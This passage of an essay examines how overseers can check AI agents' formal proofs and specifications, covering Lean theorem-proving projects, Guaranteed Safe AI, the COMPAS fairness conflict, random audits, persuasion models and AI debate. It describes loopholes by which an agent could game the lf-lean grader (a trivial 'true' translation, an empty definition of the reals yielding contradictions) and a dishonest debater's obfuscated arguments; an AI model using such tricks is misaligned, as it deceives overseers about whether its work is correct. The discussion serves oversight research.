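AI agents can now do the whole job of a presenter. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system from GitHub in which agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, the agents proved more than 1,200 theorems. They also found real bugs in the software that flies a drone.

The bugs are easier to interpret than the theorems, because a real bug is a fault in the code no matter who decided to look for it. But 1,200 theorems could cover nearly everything that matters about three codebases or only what was easy to prove, and an overseer can't tell which from the total. She can therefore let an AI system choose freely what to prove when she wants to find faults, but should control the choice much more strictly when she wants reassurance.

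*Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes a fault-finding project. An agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote and refined specifications for pKVM, the part of Android that keeps virtual machines separate. It found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak or corrupt memory. The agent built on a specification framework that researchers had already developed, so it didn't have to decide everything itself.

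Developers don't agree on how well AI systems write specifications. In *Using algebra and LLMs to verify a flight-plan bug fix in Lean*, jameshh describes an attempt to verify a fix for the software fault behind the 2023 failure of UK air traffic control, and found language models "not great at specs, excellent at grinding routine proofs". That is one person's experience with one problem, but it fits the benchmark results for ordinary software, where models wrote correct specifications far more often than complete ones.

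For *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, staff at Theorem Labs wrote one specification for a whole set of tasks instead of a separate one for each. The tasks were to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook into Lean from Rocq, another language for formal proofs, and AI agents did the work. The specification defined a correct translation, and a program applied it to each statement to produce the theorem that the agent had to prove. The agents completed 1,237 of the translations (97%) without help. People solved six very hard ones, and the agents then finished the other 33.

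Theorem Labs required a translation to match the original in structure, part by part. The more obvious requirement, that the two be *isomorphic*, is too weak for statements. Two types of data are isomorphic if one can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This works for lists and numbers, but it makes any two true statements isomorphic, because one can convert the proof of one into the proof of the other. An agent could then translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and, provided that the compiler is correct, prove that the translation is valid.

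Another loophole involved some Rocq files that assume the real numbers exist and have certain properties, without defining them. An agent could define the real numbers in Lean as an empty set while keeping the assumption that some exist. From this contradiction it could prove anything, including that every translation is correct, so the grading program has to check for this as well.

With this method, people have to review only one definition, however many translations the agents produce. But a mistake in the definition can affect all the translations, so they have to review it very carefully. The company estimates that the whole task would have taken people about 2.75 years of work by hand, whereas its staff spent about 15 hours on the six hard statements. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the 15 hours don't include designing the definition or building the system around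 it.

The method also works only when the task is to preserve a program's behavior, as in translating it or speeding it up. A perfect translation of the flawed pump's software would still give bolus doses during the low-battery alarm. Someone has to decide what the original should do, and there is no general definition of that.

This problem is most severe for AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts: a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which provides a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The paper says the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally set by "collective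 deliberation". The developer would therefore have to provide the evidence, but ideally wouldn't decide what counts as safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 is having no specification, and level 7 is a specification of everything that people might want in every context. At level 3, people write a few limited properties by hand. At level 5, AI systems write the specification in parts and people audit every part. At level 6, people write comprehensive properties by hand, which takes a great deal of effort.

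At Level 5, the presenter proposes and the overseer decides, so the human auditors would need their own list to notice what the AI system left out. Some requirements are also hard to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

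Whoever writes the world model also has influence, because the proof holds only relative to that model. If the model leaves out a way in which people could get hurt, the verifier will miss it even if the specification forbids all harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and to allow for its own errors. They note that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof about *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

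A related proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), would have AI agents learn their own world models and refine them as they act. The agents could then detect and correct departures from "intended specifications". People would still have to say what they intend, but the proofs would rely on a model built largely by the system being checked. Overseers would therefore have to audit the model as carefully as the list of theorems.

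### When good properties conflict

Even an overseer who thinks of everything can't always put everything she wants on the list. A hospital might want a pump to stop whenever there could be a blockage, and never to interrupt a drug that is keeping a patient alive. If a sensor reports a possible blockage while the pump is delivering such a drug, the pump can't do both.

The best-known conflict of this kind is about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who weren't charged with a new crime within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

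Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both races. In ProPublica's data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a medium or high rating were later charged with a new crime. Each side could support its claim with correct calculations about the same people.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why the two kinds of fairness conflict. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

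- The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The *precision*, *v*, is the share of people the tool flags who do reoffend.
- The *miss rate*, *m*, is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag.
- The *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

Any three of these normally determine the fourth. The tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each correct flag, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives

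*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 20%:

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 100 | 40 |
| Other people the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
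| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. The company could prove that precision and miss rates are the same in both groups, and its critics could prove that false-positive rates differ. If an overseer required a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups and kept the miss rates equal, the tool would flag 160 people in the second group who reoffend and 160 who don't. Precision in that group would fall to 50%, while it stayed at 80% in the first.

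No tool that flags any reoffenders can make all three rates equal across groups unless the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly. An overseer who requires all three properties will have to reject every realistic tool. If she drops one, she is deciding that the other two matter more, and if she leaves the choice to the developer, the developer will make that decision for her.

The base rates also depend on the choice of what to count. ProPublica counted new charges, not new crimes, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. If the police charge people from one group more readily than people from the other for the same behavior, the base rates will differ even if the behavior doesn't. A proof about precision that holds for charges may then be wrong for crimes.

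Better proofs won't settle which kind of fairness matters more, so someone with the authority to decide has to choose openly. If she chooses equal precision, she can keep equal false-positive rates on the list, mark it as refuted, and show both groups' rates next to it. Defendants and their lawyers can then see how the choice disadvantages them and argue against it.

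## Can random questions or a rival presenter expose what was left out?

Suppose a hospital's committee has a list of 100 properties that a pump should have, but can afford only 20 proofs. It can't tell which properties matter most or which are most likely to fail. It could ask for proofs of 20 chosen at random. It could also let someone who would gain from finding a fault, such as a competing manufacturer, choose the properties.

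### The chance of drawing a fault

If three of the 100 properties fail and the committee draws 20 at random, it misses all three only when they are among the 80 it didn't draw. The probability is 80/100 for the first, then 79/99 for the second and 78/98 for the third. The product is about 0.51, so the committee draws at least one failing property about 49% of the time.

In general, if *f* of *n* properties fail and the overseer draws *k* different ones, her chance of drawing at least one failing property is

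1 − C(*n* − *f*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For five draws from the flawed pump's ten properties, this is 11/12. With 100 properties, it gives:

| Properties drawn | One fails | Three fail | Ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| 20 | 20% | 49% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

Random questions are good at exposing careless work but are unlikely to find a single fault. On a long list, the share of failing properties matters much more than the length. If 300 of 10,000 properties fail, 76 random draws will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only three fail, that drops to about 2%.

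A presenter can exploit this if she has a say in who writes the list. If she adds 900 trivial properties to the original 100, the committee's chance of finding at least one of the three faults in 20 draws falls from 49% to about 6%.

If the committee skips the lottery and checks the 20 properties that seem most important, a manufacturer who guesses which 20 those are can neglect the other 80. However the committee picks its 20, the average chance of being picked across the 100 properties is 20%, so at least one property has a chance of 20% or less. A uniform draw gives every property exactly 20%, so no other method is more likely to catch a single fault in the place where the committee is least likely to look.

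### Why the system must come before the questions

If the manufacturer can change the pump's software after the draw, she can repair the faults the committee asked about and leave the rest, like a student who sees the exam questions in advance and studies only those. All 20 proofs will then be valid, but they will be weak evidence about the other 80 properties, because she worked on these 20 after learning that they counted.

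To prevent this, the manufacturer can publish a cryptographic hash of the software before the draw. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The committee then accepts only proofs about software that matches the published hash. The draw also has to be unpredictable, so the committee might base it on the following week's lottery numbers.

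Repeated attempts also make a faulty pump more likely to pass. A pump with three faults passes a draw of 20 about 51% of the time. If the manufacturer may submit the same pump three times, and the committee ignores the earlier results, the pump has an 88% chance of passing at least once. A manufacturer should be free to repair a fault and try again, but the committee should then make a fresh draw and ask again about every property that failed before.

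If the manufacturer doesn't prove a randomly drawn property, the property may be false, or it may be true but too hard to prove. The committee can reduce this ambiguity by having her state before the draw which of the 100 properties she can prove. If she claims all 100 and then doesn't prove one that is drawn, she has broken a promise. If she claims only 97, the committee can ask about the other three without waiting for the draw to pick them.

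### What one check can establish

Economists have worked out how much an overseer can learn if she hears a claim with several parts and can check only one. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who makes a request that is justified only for some combinations of two facts. He knows both facts and wants the listener to say yes regardless. The listener knows how common each combination is and can check one of the two facts without error. She commits in advance to a rule chosen to make as few wrong decisions as possible. Her only way to punish a lie is to refuse the request.

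Suppose that a pump is acceptable only if it has two properties, and that the overseer wants to accept every pump that has both. She then has to accept a pump whenever the property she checks holds. A pump with only the first property gets through if she checks the first, and a pump with only the second gets through if she checks the second. She always checks one or the other, so these two chances of error add up to at least 1. She can reduce them by sometimes rejecting good pumps, but that is a third kind of error. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the three chances of error add up to at least 1 under any rule.

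They also prove that some very simple rule is always optimal. The speaker states both facts, and the listener rejects the request if it would be unjustified even if he were telling the truth. Otherwise she either rejects him anyway or checks one of the two facts, and she needs at most one toss of a fair coin to choose among these options. If she checks a fact, she accepts only if he told the truth about it.

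The best rule errs at most one-third of the time. To see why, let δ be the share of requests that are justified. A listener who rejects every request is wrong with probability δ. A listener who checks a random fact accepts at most half of the unjustified requests, so she is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two numbers is largest when δ is one-third, and then both equal one-third.

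Random checking isn't always best, though. A listener can sometimes do better by letting the speaker choose the evidence and setting a high bar for it. Suppose the two facts are scores between 0 and 1, all pairs of scores are equally likely, and the request is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who checks one score at random makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. If she lets the speaker choose which score to show, and accepts the request when that score is at least 2/3, she is wrong about 17% of the time, and no rule can improve on that.

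Randomness helps more when facts are informative only in combination. In another of their examples, a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. Suppose each witness could have told any of ten equally likely stories. A judge who asks the lawyer what both witnesses said and then checks one at random errs 5% of the time, compared with 9% under the best rule without randomness.

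An overseer with little time can also tell the presenter which proof to show. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, describes a seller who could prove whether each attribute of a product is good, but can show the buyer only one. If the seller can choose any good attribute to show, the buyer learns only that there is at least one. If both sides expect her to show the *first* good attribute in a fixed order, and she shows the fourth, the buyer also learns that the first three are bad. The seller has no reason to depart from the order, because skipping a good attribute would make her product look worse. The committee could apply this method to its own list, provided the manufacturer can prove every property the pump has.

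### When a single check reveals everything

In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) found that one check can sometimes reveal everything the speaker knows. For example, a job candidate has a math score of 6 and a coding score of 2, and his salary will depend on what the firm thinks they add up to. The firm can test only one skill. It lets him set the odds of each test, and he is supposed to set them in proportion to his scores, at 75% for math and 25% for coding.

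The firm learns both scores from either test. If it gives the math test and sees a 6, it infers from the 3:1 odds that his coding score is 2. If it gives the coding test and sees a 2, it infers that his math score is 6. Suppose he sets equal odds instead, to suggest that he is as good at coding as at math. Half the time the firm sees a 6 and credits him with a total of 12, and half the time it sees a 2 and credits him with a total of 4. The average is 8, his true total, so he gains nothing. The same is true of any other odds.

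This works only for some kinds of payoff. Carroll and Egorov show that full learning is possible if having more of one quality never makes another quality more valuable to the speaker. It is impossible if only the weakest quality counts. Suppose each skill is scored 0 or 1, and the candidate's pay depends on the lower score. To stop a candidate who can code but knows no math from claiming both skills, the firm must always test math. In the reverse case it must always test coding, but it can test only one skill per candidate.

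Pump safety is more like the second case, since a perfect flow limiter doesn't make up for giving a bolus during an alarm. So an overseer who needs every property to hold can't expect to learn everything from one clever check, and the odds in the table still apply.

Even in the favorable case, the result requires that the candidate know his own scores exactly and that the test measure them without error. The firm also has to know how his pay depends on its beliefs. It doesn't need to know how common each combination of scores is, which makes the method less demanding than Glazer and Rubinstein's. A manufacturer often doesn't know which properties her own pump lacks, and then no rule for questioning her can reveal them.

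### When does a rival bring out the truth?

A rival presenter may know more about pumps than the committee does and has a reason to use that knowledge. In the classic analysis, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information depends on the person deciding. A decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can assume the worst about anything a party leaves out. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition isn't enough in general.

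Competition can make up for her ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings she may need both competition and a sophisticated skepticism. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who devised the example of the prosecutor and the judge, say full disclosure requires that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. That party must also be able to show it. For example, a competitor that wants to expose the flawed pump can't help the hospital if it can't get hold of one.

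Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied parties who speak in turn and can prove only some of what they know. They found that even with this limited evidence, a decision maker who knows only that the parties want opposite things may be able to reach the truth, because one of them always has an incentive to correct her mistakes.

Lipman's lectures illustrate this with two lawyers arguing over damages. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a high figure and has no evidence. The defendant's lawyer wants a low one and can prove only that the damages are *not* some particular amount, if that is true. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure first, and the judge accepts it unless the defendant's lawyer refutes it. If she does, the judge accepts whatever figure she names instead.

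Suppose the true damages are $50,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer asks for $80,000, the defendant's lawyer proves her wrong and names one dollar. If she asks for $50,000, he can't refute it. So she tells the truth, and the judge gets the right answer without knowing what range of damages is plausible. This works only if the defendant's lawyer hears the figure before deciding what to refute. The rule is also harsh on honest mistakes, because if the plaintiff's lawyer overestimates the damages by a dollar, her client may end up with almost nothing.

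A hospital could use the same order of moves without the harsh penalty. The manufacturer first states that the pump has all 100 properties, and a rival then tries to show that it lacks one. The committee needs to accept only those of the rival's claims that it can check.

### Refuting takes one run

The rival has a big advantage in a dispute about a safety property. The manufacturer has to show that the pump stays within its maximum rate in every possible run, whereas the rival needs only one finite run in which the pump exceeds it. The committee can check that run by repeating the same steps on its own pump. The rival doesn't have to understand the manufacturer's proofs or write her own. Similarly, the agent that fuzzed lean-zip needed only a malformed archive to crash the program's parser.

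She doesn't have this advantage with liveness properties, because no finite run can refute them. She could try to prove that the pump can repeat a silent loop forever, but a recording wouldn't be enough, and some systems never return to exactly the same state. The committee can restore her advantage by asking for a deadline, such as an alarm within 30 seconds, which turns the liveness property into a safety property.

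A rival's failure to refute a safety property is not a substitute for a proof, because some properties are false even though nobody can find the run that refutes them. Suppose the pump exceeds its maximum rate only after someone types a particular 20-digit code. At a million codes a second, trying them all would take about three million years. A rival with the software could read the code if it were stored there, but a devious programmer could store only its hash. The rival might still point to this strange check and ask what it is for. The committee could also ask the manufacturer to prove that the pump stays within the maximum rate, which she can't do.

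### Rivals who stay silent

Competing manufacturers don't always want the truth to come out. If both buy the same faulty motor controller, each would hurt its own sales by exposing it. They could also agree not to expose faults in each other's pumps. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fails when a fault would embarrass every company, even if they compete over everything else.

The hospital might therefore offer a reward to any outsider who refutes a property. The reward must exceed what the manufacturer would pay for silence, and the outsider must be free to speak. Lipman describes a result by Onuchic and Ramos about two people who share a piece of evidence about both of them and each want to look as good as possible. If either can publish it alone, the evidence is always disclosed, by the same unraveling argument as for a single seller, but if both must agree, it stays hidden whenever it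 would make either of them look worse than silence does. A tester who needs the manufacturer's permission to publish is in much the same position as two people who must agree.

Honest rivals can also share a blind spot. If three testers each have a 30% chance of missing a fault, independently of one another, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they learned from the same textbook and miss the same things, all three miss it 30% of the time, and the second and third testers add nothing. Two copies of one AI model may be an extreme case of such a shared blind spot.

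A rival can also be selective. A competitor who wants a sound pump rejected might present ten real but trivial faults, such as a display that dims two seconds late. Neither side has lied, but the committee still has to judge which faults matter, and it lacked the knowledge to do that from the start.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2001, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein modelled a debate in which two parties each try to persuade a third. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using debate to supervise AI. A person asks a question, two AI systems give answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

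The person chooses the question, and the debaters then save the judge work by choosing what to argue about. Suppose an answer depends on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, too many to read. But if the answer is wrong, a debater who knows why can point to a false claim at each level, and the judge has to examine only the last one.

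Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them, much like presenters who can show only valid proofs. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six.

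Later experiments used text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave two language models a story that the judges couldn't read and told them to defend opposite answers to a question about it. The researchers chose the question, and the debaters chose which passages to quote. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but gave mixed results otherwise, so it may not help a regulator who already has the pump's code but can't make sense of it.

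In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested people who had their own opinions about COVID-19. The researchers picked disputed claims about it, and AI systems picked the evidence. People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after hearing two opposing systems than after hearing one adviser. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the right answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether debate exposes a problem that nobody has thought of.

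The theory has had to deal with *obfuscated arguments*, a trick that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with, say, 100 steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither side can tell which. The honest debater loses because she can't point to the bad step, just as a rival loses if the run she needs is too hard to find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules to deal with this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and the prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low. An honest estimator can call each of the 100 steps 99% likely without finding the bad one. The prover doesn't know which step is bad either, so it can't easily show that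 any of these estimates is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A chain in which all 100 steps must hold isn't stable. If each step is independently 99% likely to hold, the whole chain is only about 37% likely to hold. The proof is about idealised debaters and doesn't establish that trained AI systems will behave this way.

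In this version the overseer still chooses the main question, but the prover chooses the smaller claims, which gives the prover back some control over the agenda. A prover that defends "the pump is safe" might break it into claims about flow, alarms and the reservoir, and leave out the clock. Even if every estimate were accurate, someone would still have to notice that these claims together don't show the pump is safe.

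The wording of the main question also affects what a rival can expose. If a judge asks whether the flawed pump has the seven properties in its file, an honest rival has to agree that it does. If she asks whether there is any reason not to connect the pump to a patient, the rival can bring up the bolus during an alarm. The wider question lets the rival raise faults that the seven properties don't cover, but no proof checker can settle it, so the judge has to decide how much each fault matters.

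Even the widest question helps only if something prompts the right answer. The pump without an air sensor could pass a test of all 100 properties if none of them concerned air. A rival could expose the problem in minutes by letting a bubble into the line and recording that no alarm sounds. But she would have to think of trying this, and she may not if her own pumps also lack an air sensor.
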